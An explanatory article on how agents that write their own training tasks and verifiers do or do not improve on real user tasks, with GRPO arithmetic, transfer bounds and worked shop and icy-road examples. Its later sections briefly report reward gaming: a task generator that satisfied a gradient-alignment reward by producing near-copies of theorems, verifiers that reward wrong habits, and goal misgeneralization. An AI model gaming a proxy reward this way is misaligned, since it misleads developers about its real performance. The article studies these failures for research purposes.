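# Transfer from self-generated training tasks to real target tasks in agent self-improvement

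## How agents set their own training tasks

An AI agent here means a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to search a database, run code, open web pages or send messages. Developers commonly improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This requires many tasks, each with a way to tell success from failure, and writing them by hand is slow and expensive. Several research groups, most of them from 2025 onwards, have therefore let the model write both the tasks and the means of scoring them. The agent trains on these tasks, and its developers then test it on tasks written by people.

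*Self-generated tasks* are the exercises an agent sets itself, and *target tasks* are those users will bring to it. Practice on self-generated tasks is worth the computing time only if it raises success on target tasks. *Transfer* here means that increase, though the word is often used more broadly. Jiang's (2023) doctoral thesis on automatic training programmes, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses it for deploying a model on any data whose distribution differs from that of its training data, whether or not the model then does well.

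### The basic terms

The *environment* is everything the agent acts on. In a shop, this is the database, the tools that read and change it, and the customer the agent is talking to. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a function call or a question to the customer, and gets an observation back. Much of the environment stays hidden until the agent asks about it. A *task* is an instruction together with a rule for deciding whether the agent has carried it out.

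An agent's *policy* is how it chooses its next action, given everything it has seen so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation, so training the policy means changing the model's weights. Because the model samples from those probabilities, its attempts at the same task can differ. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the first message to the last. The *reward* is the rollout's numerical score, which for agents is usually a single 1 or 0 given at the end.

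Self-generated tasks have no real customer whose satisfaction could be measured, so a *proxy reward* replaces the true measure of success. It may come from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the task is done, or from a *judge*, a language model that scores the attempt. The model or role that writes tasks is the *generator*, and the one that attempts them and learns from the results is the *solver*. A single model can fill both roles with different prompts.

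### One turn of the loop

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained a customer-service agent for an online shop, using a setting from Tau-Bench, a public benchmark for such agents. The shop consists of a database of customers, orders and products, with about fifteen tools for reading and changing it. The task generator starts with only the tools' documentation and one customer's user ID, so it explores the database by calling the tools. One call returns the customer's name, email address, payment methods and order numbers, another opens an order, and a third looks up a product.

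Suppose the generator has found a customer called Olivia Nguyen with a skateboard in one of her orders. It writes an instruction saying that she wants to return the skateboard and have the refund sent to her PayPal account. It also writes a verifier, a few lines of Python that open the order afterwards and return "true" if the skateboard's item number is marked for return and the refund goes to the right account. The generator must also write an example solution and three near misses, such as a return of the wrong item. A fixed program then runs all of these and checks that the example solution passes the verifier and the near misses fail. If not, the generator gets the error message and revises the task.

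The same model then acts as the solver. Another copy of the model receives the instruction, plays the customer and gives out the details bit by bit. In a successful attempt, the solver might ask for an email address, find the account, open the order, confirm the refund method and call the return function. A failed attempt might refund the wrong account or use up the fifteen steps that Zhou and colleagues allowed. After each attempt, the verifier inspects the database and gives a score of 1 or 0. The training algorithm uses these scores to adjust the model, and the loop continues with more tasks. In one version of the experiment, each round had 32 tasks with eight attempts each, or 256 rollouts.

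Designs differ in what changes from round to round. In the shop experiment, the generator was a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B (a small open model from Meta), and the solver drew its tasks from a set prepared before training. In other systems, the generator also learns, and the tasks change as the solver improves.

### How a score changes the model

The adjustment uses a policy gradient method, which raises the probability of actions in rollouts that did well and lowers it for actions in rollouts that did badly, in proportion to how well or badly they did. If rewards are 1 or 0 and aren't compared with anything, failed rollouts contribute nothing, so training amounts to imitating the model's own successes, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The standard remedy, which Jiang sets out, is to subtract a baseline from the reward, roughly the reward expected in that situation. The difference is called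 the *advantage*. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

Older methods take the baseline from a second neural network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. For language models this is expensive, since the critic is typically as large as the model itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, dispenses with the critic. The solver attempts the same task $G$ times, and the average of the group serves as the baseline:

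$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i), \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the actions in that rollout. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make rollout $i$ more likely. The size of the advantage $A_i$ sets how far to move them, and its sign determines whether the update makes the rollout more or less likely. The full method also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference model.

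Suppose two of eight attempts at the skateboard return succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. With a single success, the advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the task contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on variants of the method, explains.) A task is therefore useful only while the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which is one reason so much work on self-generated tasks concerns difficulty. Because a lone success has such a large advantage, the update pushes the model hard towards a mistake if the verifier was wrong to accept it.

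GRPO's advantage measures only how an attempt compares with others from the same prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than earlier methods did.

The generator can learn in the same way. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a batch of queries and answers each of them several times. The method does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, and its simplest version gives the generator the negative of the solver's reward. If the solver's average rewards on three queries are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the generator's advantages are −0.4, 0 and +0.4, so it becomes more likely to write queries like the third, on which the solver did worst.

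### Where the idea came from

This scheme predates the language models that now use it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) split one agent into two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it. For example, she might move through a maze, flip some switches and stop. Bob must then undo what she did, or repeat it after a reset. If Alice took $t_A$ steps and Bob $t_B$, Bob's reward is $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice's is $\gamma\max(0,\,t_B-t_A)$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is set to all the steps remaining after Alice's turn. With a limit of 30 steps for the two together, Alice earns $20\gamma$ for a five-step task at which Bob fails, but only $2\gamma$ for a fourteen-step one. Her best choice is therefore the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, and the difficulty rises as he learns.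 *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) extended the approach to robots that handle objects.

Alice could set tasks only within a world that people had already built. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let the generator build part of the world. A developer supplies an environment with blanks in it, such as a maze whose walls have not been placed, and the generator fills them in. Random filling seldom produces anything like a maze, and a generator rewarded for the solver's failure tends to wall off the goal. They therefore trained a second solver and rewarded the generator for the gap between the two solvers' scores, an estimate of what decision theorists call regret. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze because both solvers fail it. Jiang distinguishes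 this line of work from earlier automatic curricula, which start from a known distribution of target tasks, whereas environment design starts only from a space of possible ones. With language models, nobody has to define the blanks, since a model can write a task in plain words and its verifier in code. The shop agent is one such system from 2025, and its authors include Sukhbaatar and Levine, a co-author of the environment-design paper. In another, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes small programming puzzles, solves them and learns from both activities.

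### How much of it is self-generated

The terms "self-generated" and "data-free" are used for quite different setups. A training run needs an environment, instructions, a standard of correctness and a score, and each of these systems gets part of that from outside the model.

| System | Who writes the tasks | Where the score comes from | What else comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, self-improvement | A fixed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model | Verifiers by that same copy | Database, tools, a prompt with a sample task |
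| Zhou and colleagues, distillation | The same fixed copy | No score: the small model imitates every demonstration | Demonstrations by a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model in training | Python, which runs the programs and compares the answers | The choice of three puzzle types |
| Kuba and colleagues | The model in training | A separate reward model, plus a quality score from the starting model | Task templates in the prompt |

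In Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, a method that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, the model writes a task from the tool documentation, attempts it and judges its own transcript, so nothing outside the model checks the score. In Absolute Zero, the model can write a program and an input, but Python computes the output. The reference answer is therefore correct even if the puzzle is pointless.

These differences affect what a good result is evidence for. In distillation, the small model copies the behaviour of a better one, so its improvement on target tasks may come more from the teacher than from the tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that task quality mattered much more without a teacher. Even their self-improvement runs had some human help, since the prompt for the shop generator includes a complete sample task for the model to use as a pattern, in which a customer asks to cancel an order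 and then decides she wants an exchange.

### Why board games are a different case

Self-play became well known through board games, and Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Neither method uses human examples, but the comparison does not extend to transfer.

The rules of Go are fixed, so a program that trains by playing itself earns its reward under the same rules that apply in a match against a person. Opponents vary, and an unusual style of play may lead to positions the program has seldom seen, but game theory offers some protection. Jiang notes that a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only their own. A player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy does no worse, on average, against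 any other opponent than against the equilibrium opponent, though actual programs only approximate such a strategy.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017. In checkers, backgammon and Go, the players compete for an external reward, whereas Alice and Bob play for an internal one, in the hope that Bob will later do better at other tasks. In one of their experiments, the practice and target tasks are nearly the same: in a corridor of 25 cells, Bob practises walking back to a given cell, and the target task is to walk to a given cell. They also argue that in a finite, deterministic environment, where play can start from any state and Bob can always undo or repeat what Alice did, Bob at equilibrium knows the quickest way from every state to every other. His practice then covers any target task that consists of reaching a given state. This argument requires that Alice can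 propose every such state. In their experiments outside the corridor, they mixed self-play with episodes of the target task and its real reward, so those results show that self-play can reduce the practice needed on the target task, but not that it can replace that practice.

Transfer is less certain for a shop agent that trains only on its own tasks, because no rule of the environment determines what customers will ask for and the model itself writes the code that checks whether a task is done. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the generated tasks may not match real ones, but expect a benefit "as long as there are common similarities and shared skill-sets". It is hard to tell from the skateboard example how much the generated and real tasks share. In one of the benchmark's own tasks, a customer named Fatima Johnson wants to cancel all her pending orders, return only a watch, and know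 her total refund, and she would rather not reveal much about herself.

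## The gap between the training objective and the target objective

How much training on generated tasks helps an agent with real ones, and whether it can do harm, depends on how two quantities move together. The first is the agent's success on its training tasks, as measured by its own scoring. The second is its success on the tasks people bring, as those people would measure it. In *AgentEvolver*, Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) define both quantities exactly for a self-training agent system they built at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab.

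### Two objectives in one environment

Zhai and colleagues start their definitions from an environment without rewards, $\mathcal{E}=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{P})$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\mathcal{P}(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Unlike a standard reinforcement-learning environment, $\mathcal{E}$ has no reward function and no discount factor, which would make later rewards count for less.

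The wishes of users enter through $p_{\text{target}}(g)$, the probability that a user's next task is $g$. Each task has a true reward function $R_g$. Let $V_\theta(g)$ be the true reward that an agent with weights $\theta$ can expect on task $g$, averaged over starting states. For an agent that gets a single 1 or 0 at the end of a rollout, this is simply its probability of success. The target objective is the average over users' tasks:

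$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta)=\sum_g p_{\text{target}}(g)\,V_\theta(g)$$

The developer knows neither $p_{\text{target}}$ nor $R_g$ in advance, so the system has to produce a substitute for each. A task-making function, $F_{\text{task}}$, takes the environment and returns a distribution over tasks, $p_{\text{train}}$. A reward-making function, $F_{\text{reward}}$, takes the environment and a task and returns a proxy reward for that task. If $\hat V_\theta(g)$ is the proxy reward the agent can expect on task $g$, the training objective is

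$$J_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g)\,\hat V_\theta(g),\qquad p_{\text{train}}=F_{\text{task}}(\mathcal{E})$$

The design problem is to choose the two functions so that raising $J_{\text{train}}$ also raises $J_{\text{target}}$. In the shop experiment, the generator serves as both because it writes both the instructions and the verifiers. In AgentEvolver, a model explores the environment and turns what it finds into tasks, and a judge scores the attempts when the environment provides no reward.

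Zhai and colleagues describe $p_{\text{train}}$ as emulating the unknown $p_{\text{target}}$. The definitions alone give no reason to expect this, because $F_{\text{task}}$ takes only the environment as its input. Two shops with the same database and tools would get the same training tasks even if one shop's customers mostly returned things and the other's mostly changed their addresses. Information about users must come from elsewhere, such as the model's general knowledge of what customers ask for, or a written description of their preferences, which AgentEvolver's generator also accepts.

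### Splitting the gap in two

The two objectives differ in their tasks and in their rewards. Adding and subtracting $\sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g)V_\theta(g)$, the agent's true success on its own training tasks, separates these differences:

$$J_{\text{target}}-J_{\text{train}}=\underbrace{\sum_g\big(p_{\text{target}}(g)-p_{\text{train}}(g)\big)V_\theta(g)}_{\text{task mismatch}}+\underbrace{\sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g)\big(V_\theta(g)-\hat V_\theta(g)\big)}_{\text{reward error}}$$

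Perfect verifiers would not remove the mismatch between generated tasks and users' tasks. Reward error would remain even if the generator reproduced users' tasks exactly. If the task mismatch and reward error terms add up to a negative number, the training score overstates how well the agent does for users.

For rewards of 1 or 0, Zhou and colleagues distinguish false positives, in which the agent gets a 1 without fulfilling the request, from false negatives, in which it gets a 0 despite doing nothing wrong. On any task, $V_\theta-\hat V_\theta$ is the share of attempts that are false negatives minus the share that are false positives, so the two can cancel. A verifier that wrongly accepts a fifth of all attempts and wrongly rejects another fifth adds nothing to the gap, although it gives the wrong reward on two attempts in five. Conversely, if a judge scores every attempt 0.1 too high, the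 gap grows by 0.1 but the updates stay the same, since GRPO subtracts the group's average.

The size of the task mismatch has a limit, which depends on how far apart the two task mixes are. The usual measure is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_g\big|p_{\text{target}}(g)-p_{\text{train}}(g)\big|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the training and target mixes is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no task in common. It equals the share of the training mix that a developer would have to move to other tasks to match the target mix. Because success rates lie between 0 and 1, the worst case is an agent that always succeeds on the tasks with too much weight in training and always fails on those with too little. Its task mismatch is $-\mathrm{TV}$. In the most favourable case the mismatch is $+\mathrm{TV}$, and every other agent falls between these two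 values.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use the same distance in a related setting, where an agent rewrites its own prompts, code and tools while the language model stays fixed. They prove a lower bound on how much a series of such changes raises expected reward on users' tasks. If those tasks drift along the way, they subtract the accumulated total variation from the bound. Their guarantee relies on testing each proposed change on a sample of real user tasks, which an agent that trains only on its own tasks does not have.

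A developer who has some real tasks can mix them with the self-generated ones. Zhai and colleagues define the mixture as $p_{\text{hybrid}}=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{target}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{task}}$, where $p_{\text{task}}$ is the self-generated distribution. It differs from the target distribution by $p_{\text{target}}-p_{\text{hybrid}}=\lambda(p_{\text{target}}-p_{\text{task}})$, so an equal mixture ($\lambda=1/2$) halves the task mismatch if the agent's success rates are held fixed.

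### A worked example

Suppose a shop agent gets three kinds of request, and its verifiers make no mistakes.

| Kind of request | Share of target tasks | Share of training tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return one item | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exchange one item | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Make several changes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Before training, the training score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the target score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.34. After training, the training score has risen by 0.27 to 0.71, while the target score has fallen by 0.04 to 0.30.

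The agent may learn to end the conversation after one return or exchange because nine in ten training tasks need only one. It then fails every request for several changes. Its score on those requests drops by 0.3, which lowers its overall score by only 0.03 when they make up a tenth of the tasks, but by 0.15 when they make up half.

The total variation distance between the two mixes is ½ × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5. The task mismatch goes from −0.10 to −0.41, which is within this limit both times. The limit stays the same because training changed the agent and not the mixes. It is also too loose to guarantee any rise in the target score, however much the training score rises. The mismatch could be at the top of its range before training and at the bottom afterwards, so the change in the target score can fall short of the change in the training score by up to twice the distance, which is 1 here.

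An unbalanced mix of training tasks does not always make an agent sacrifice one kind of request. If the agent can learn all three kinds and tell them apart, it gains nothing by giving one up. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the agent can observe and whether training includes every kind of target task.

Now suppose the verifier mistakenly checks only the first change in requests with several changes. Before training, the agent gets the first change right in 40% of attempts and completes the whole request in 30%. After training, it gets the first change right in 80% of attempts but never completes the whole request. The training score rises by 0.34, from 0.45 to 0.79, while the target score falls by 0.04 as before. Of the final gap of −0.49, task mismatch accounts for −0.41 and reward error for only −0.08.

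That −0.08 understates the damage. With correct verifiers, a developer who broke down the training score by kind of request would see the score for the third kind collapse. The faulty verifier instead makes that score double from 0.4 to 0.8, and training now rewards the habit that causes the failure.

### Tasks that never coincide

The limit on task mismatch is too pessimistic because it treats success on each task as independent, whereas a real agent uses the same weights for every task. Olivia Nguyen's skateboard return and Fatima Johnson's watch return both require the agent to find an account, open an order and call the same function. But if each instruction counts as a separate task, the two returns are treated as having nothing in common, and the distance between generated and real tasks is close to 1 in almost any system. Grouping instructions into kinds, as in the example above, reduces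 the distance, but this assumes that the agent does equally well on generated and real tasks of the same kind.

*CompassPlay* (2026) reports gains on target tasks that had no overlap with training. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote Python puzzles in the manner of Absolute Zero and learned to solve them. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 47.7% over three runs, although it never trained on mathematics problems. The distance between the puzzles and the benchmarks, measured by instruction, is 1, so the limit does not rule out any result. The gains were uneven, however. In a single run that trained the model only to solve tasks, not to write them, its score rose from 67.0% to 78.3% on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) but fell from 45.0% to 37.7% on AMC23 (competition problems).

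Another kind of bound relies on similarity instead of overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds an agent's shortfall on a new task in terms of its error on the training tasks and the distance from the new task to the nearest training task. A larger model reduces only the training error, so under this bound model size cannot make up for missing tasks. The bound assumes that performance varies smoothly between neighbouring tasks, which the paper acknowledges may fail where tasks change abruptly. Shop requests can change abruptly, because replacing "return" with "cancel" changes one word but requires a different function.

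Some of the bounds in this literature do not hold as written. *TopoCurate* (2026), a paper on training data for tool-using agents, bounds the gap between test and training performance by a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. As the shift in the task mix gets smaller, this divergence shrinks with the square of the shift, but the gap may shrink only in proportion to the shift. So no fixed constant makes the bound hold for every pair of mixes.

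### When a small step helps

Whether the next update helps with the target tasks depends on its direction. Suppose training moves the weights a small distance along the gradient of the training objective, with step size $\eta$. To a first approximation,

$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta+\eta\nabla J_{\text{train}})\approx J_{\text{target}}(\theta)+\eta\,\langle\nabla J_{\text{target}},\nabla J_{\text{train}}\rangle$$

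The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the two gradients' entries multiplied pair by pair. If it is positive, a small enough step on self-generated tasks raises the target objective. If it is negative, the step lowers it. With the task mix fixed during the step, the inner product is an average over every pairing of a training task with a target task:

$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{target}},\nabla J_{\text{train}}\rangle=\sum_g\sum_h p_{\text{train}}(g)\,p_{\text{target}}(h)\,\langle\nabla\hat V_\theta(g),\nabla V_\theta(h)\rangle$$

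$g$ and $h$ never have to be the same task. An update that makes the agent better at finding orders raises success on both returns and exchanges. But if an update teaches the agent to stop after one change, it raises success on returns and lowers it on requests for several changes, and this pair of tasks lowers the average.

Reward error enters through the gradient of $\hat V_\theta$, so its effect depends on how the proxy reward changes with the agent's behaviour. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the rewards on half of the training problems with coin flips. On those problems the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the gradient is zero on average and each update is noise. A selection rule that preferred problems with success rates near 50% therefore favoured the corrupted problems, which made up 82% of its choices at the start.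 The resulting model averaged 15.2% on held-out competition mathematics, compared with 37.2% for a model trained on randomly chosen problems.

The gradient condition predates language-model agents. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, illustrate it with a single weight $\theta$, a main loss $(\theta-10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss $\theta^2$. At $\theta=-20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ increases. Training on the auxiliary loss alone takes $\theta$ to 0 and cuts the main loss from 900 to 100. The same training from $\theta=5$ raises the main loss from 25 to 100. Training on a self-generated task can likewise help a weak agent and harm a better one.

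Du and colleagues do not claim that the condition ensures transfer, because it holds only locally. Their method ignores the auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicts with the main one, and they prove that training still converges on the main task. The proof requires every update to include the main task's gradient, which is missing when an agent trains only on self-generated tasks.

Some evidence also suggests that gradient agreement is a poor predictor of final performance. *ForkMerge* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with two image-recognition tasks, gradient conflict was not strongly correlated with harm to the target task, and the harm could be worse when the gradients agreed closely. A conflicting task may slow learning on the target's training examples while reducing overfitting to them. The first-order condition describes one small step on an exact objective, but training takes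 many steps on estimates from small samples.

### Checking the condition without target tasks

Computing $\nabla J_{\text{target}}$ requires target tasks and their true scores, which the setup assumes the developer lacks. Researchers who use the condition in practice therefore use a small trusted set of problems as a stand-in for the target. They usually compare the gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their length.

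Yang and colleagues used such a set to choose problems from an existing collection of 34,000. The target was the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach another number. Countdown problems made up about 12% of the collection. Random choice kept that share and led to a test score of 10.4%. Choosing problems of medium difficulty cut the share to between 8% and 1.5%, yet the score rose to 15.2%. Choosing by gradient alignment started with 93% Countdown problems and reached 34.0%. Even ten trusted problems were enough for a score of 32.7%. The share of Countdown problems matters a great deal here, but the medium-difficulty result shows that it isn't the only factor.

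*CompassPlay* uses the trusted set to guide the generator, which receives a higher reward for puzzles whose gradients align with those of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. These problems never appear in the generator's prompts. The solver still trains only on Python puzzles, and its average mathematics score reached 50.4%, compared with 47.7% under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. That difference is about as large as the standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

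The target gradient is hard to estimate for agents that work over many steps, even when trusted tasks are available. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to repair faults in software projects and rewarded its generator for alignment with a held-out set of repair tasks. Two estimates of the target gradient, made from separate attempts at the same tasks, correlated at 0.34 with 20 tasks, 0.61 with 100 and 0.74 with 200. The target gradient also changes as the agent learns. Keeping a single estimate for the whole run lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, by 1.4 percentage points. This is a difference of seven problems, which could be partly due to chance.

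GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales each task's gradient by a different amount. Yang and colleagues prove that this preserves the expected gradient direction for each task when rewards are 0 or 1, and give a counterexample for graded rewards. The proof therefore doesn't cover judges that give graded scores, such as AgentEvolver's. Even with rewards of 0 or 1, the rescaling changes each task's weight in the average, so the combined update might not follow the gradient of $J_{\text{train}}$ exactly.

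Alignment with a trusted set is also a proxy that a generator can exploit. A second experiment in *CompassPlay* involved proving theorems in the formal language Lean. The generator received a theorem that the solver had already proved and was rewarded for new theorems whose proofs had similar gradients. A copy has almost the same gradient as the original, so it scores close to the maximum, but the solver learns nothing from it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible tasks were close copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share of close copies below 0.5% from the 60th round on.

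Training directly on the trusted problems is no substitute. When Yang and colleagues did this with AMC22, a set of competition problems, the model improved on those problems but did not generalise to other competitions. Yang and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, also warn that an unrepresentative trusted set would steer training towards the wrong tasks. Using a trusted set therefore does not remove the problem that $p_{\text{target}}$ is unknown, because a few dozen trusted tasks may not resemble what users will ask.

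### Telling transfer from other kinds of progress

As the shop example shows, the training score can rise without transfer, which requires a rise in $J_{\text{target}}$. When the generator adapts to the solver, the score may not even measure progress on self-generated tasks. A generator that keeps the solver's success rate at one half holds the training score near 0.5 however much the solver learns. If the generator drifts towards easier tasks, the score can rise without the solver learning anything.

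A developer can remove that ambiguity by setting aside a fixed batch of generated tasks and testing the agent on them. A good result rules out that the agent merely memorised its training tasks. But the held-out tasks come from the same generator and are scored by the same kind of verifier, so the test still estimates $J_{\text{train}}$ and doesn't reveal task mismatch or reward error. In the shop example with the faulty verifier, the agent would score about 0.79 on a held-out batch and 0.30 with customers.

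Transfer can be measured only by comparing the agent with itself before training, using tasks and scores from outside the training loop. Xiao and colleagues made this comparison for R-Zero, a method in which one role writes tasks and a majority vote among the solver's attempts determines the reward. They adapted it to software repair and trained for three rounds of 12,000 tasks each. The agent solved 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training, then 43.2%, 42.0% and 41.8% after successive rounds. The overall drop of four problems out of 500 is too small to establish harm, but training on 36,000 self-generated tasks produced no measurable transfer.

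## When a different mix of tasks changes the best policy

When an agent can't tell different kinds of request apart, it has to guess, and its best guess depends on how common each kind is in the training mix. An unbalanced mix need not harm an agent that can tell them apart and learn every kind. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, worked out when a shift in the mix changes the best policy. They call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, after the statistical term for a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and those it receives in use. Here the curriculum creates the difference, because a generator that selects instructive tasks produces more of some situations and fewer of others.

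### Why only hidden facts matter

Let $z$ stand for the situation, meaning everything that varies from task to task, such as whether a road is icy or which order a customer has in mind. Let $x$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ from here on, its expected reward is an average over the situations it might be in:

$$V(\pi\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,V(\pi\mid x,z),\qquad p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z)\,p(x\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,p(x\mid z')}$$

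$V(\pi\mid x,z)$ is the reward the agent would expect if the situation were $z$. It does not depend on the mix, since a fast car skids on ice just as badly whether icy roads are common or rare. The probability $p(x\mid z)$ that situation $z$ would have produced what the agent has seen does not depend on the mix either. The mix enters only through $p(z)$, the share of tasks in which $z$ holds.

Suppose the agent has seen enough to rule out every situation except one, $z^*$. Then $p(x\mid z)$ is zero for every other $z$, $p(z^*)$ cancels from the fraction, and the expected reward is $V(\pi\mid x,z^*)$. Every mix that includes $z^*$ therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so the best policy in training is also the best for users.

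If several situations remain possible, $p(z)$ does not cancel. It acts as a prior, the probability the agent should give each situation before it looks at the evidence. A different mix of tasks changes this prior and may change the best action. The best action stays the same if it is right in all the remaining situations, or if the prior changes too little to make another action better.

The argument requires *shared support*, meaning that every situation users bring also has some probability of appearing in training. If a situation never appears, for example because the generator never writes a request that the agent should query, training never rewards the right response to it, so even a perfectly visible fact doesn't help the agent.

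The argument also concerns the best policy, but real training stops a little short of it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so running to the corner scores almost as well as running to the cheese. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, and training may end with any policy whose average score is within 0.01 of the best. Training may then produce a mouse that always runs to the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 80% of the mazes it meets later, and missing it lowers its score by more than 0.5 each time, the mouse's average score will be more than 0.4 below the best, even though it can see the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can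 qualify as nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

### The icy road

Jiang and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. As an illustration, suppose driving fast earns a reward of 10 on a dry road and −50 on ice, while driving slowly earns 4 on either. If the car cannot detect the ice, it has to choose one speed for both.

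| Share of roads with ice | Always fast | Always slow | Fast on dry roads, slow on ice (possible only if the ice is visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 4 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 9.4 |
| 50% | −20 | 4 | 7 |

When a share $q$ of roads are icy, driving fast averages $10-60q$, so it beats driving slowly only when $q$ is below 10%. If a curriculum raises the share of icy roads from 5% to 50% to give the car practice, driving slowly becomes the best policy. The car then averages 4 instead of 7 when only 5% of roads are icy again. The opposite error is much worse, because a car trained with 5% icy roads drives fast and averages −20 instead of 4 when half the roads are icy.

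If the ice is visible, the best policy is the same in all three rows. Its average score varies from 9.7 to 7 only because it scores lower on icy roads.

Partial information about the road can make the same speed best under both mixes, but it doesn't always. Suppose a warning light comes on for 60% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones. When the light is on, the probability of ice is 14% if 5% of roads are icy and 75% if half are, and driving slowly is best in both cases. When it is off, those probabilities fall to 2.6% and 33%, and the best speeds differ. A developer who tested the car only with the light on would miss this difference.

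Better rewards or longer training would not correct this. Every reward in the example is already accurate, and longer training at 50% ice would only reinforce slow driving. The task mismatch term in the decomposition of the gap compares scores for a fixed policy, but here the mix also determines which policy training produces.

### An ambiguous request

The same arithmetic applies to another hypothetical example, a shop agent. A customer with two pending orders writes, "Please cancel my order." Most customers who write this mean the newer order, but some mean the older one, and the agent cannot undo a cancellation. If the agent cancels the newer order at once, its reward is 10 if the customer meant that order and −50 if not. If it asks which order the customer means, its reward is only 4, because asking takes the customer's time. Asking is best if more than 10% of such customers mean the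 older order.

A generator that is rewarded when the solver fails will write more requests that refer to the older order, because the solver tends to get those wrong. An agent trained on these requests learns to ask every user which order they mean. If the generator's requests always refer to the newer order, the agent learns never to ask. Each policy is right for its own training tasks, even though the requests are worded identically in both sets.

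What the customer wants to order is hidden from the agent only until it asks. In the shop experiment, the solver could settle most such questions by asking the simulated customer, which used up a step. Jiang and colleagues count a fact as hidden if it is random or if finding it out would use too many resources. They note that the shift does no harm when it is over goals the agent can observe. For an agent that takes written instructions, these include whatever the instruction makes plain.

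### Keeping hidden facts in proportion

A simple remedy is to let the curriculum control only the visible features of a task and to draw the hidden facts from their true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. The generator can then make the roads as winding as needed, but 5% of them are still icy. However, the car gets little practice on ice, so with limited training it may learn to choose the right speed but not how to handle a slide.

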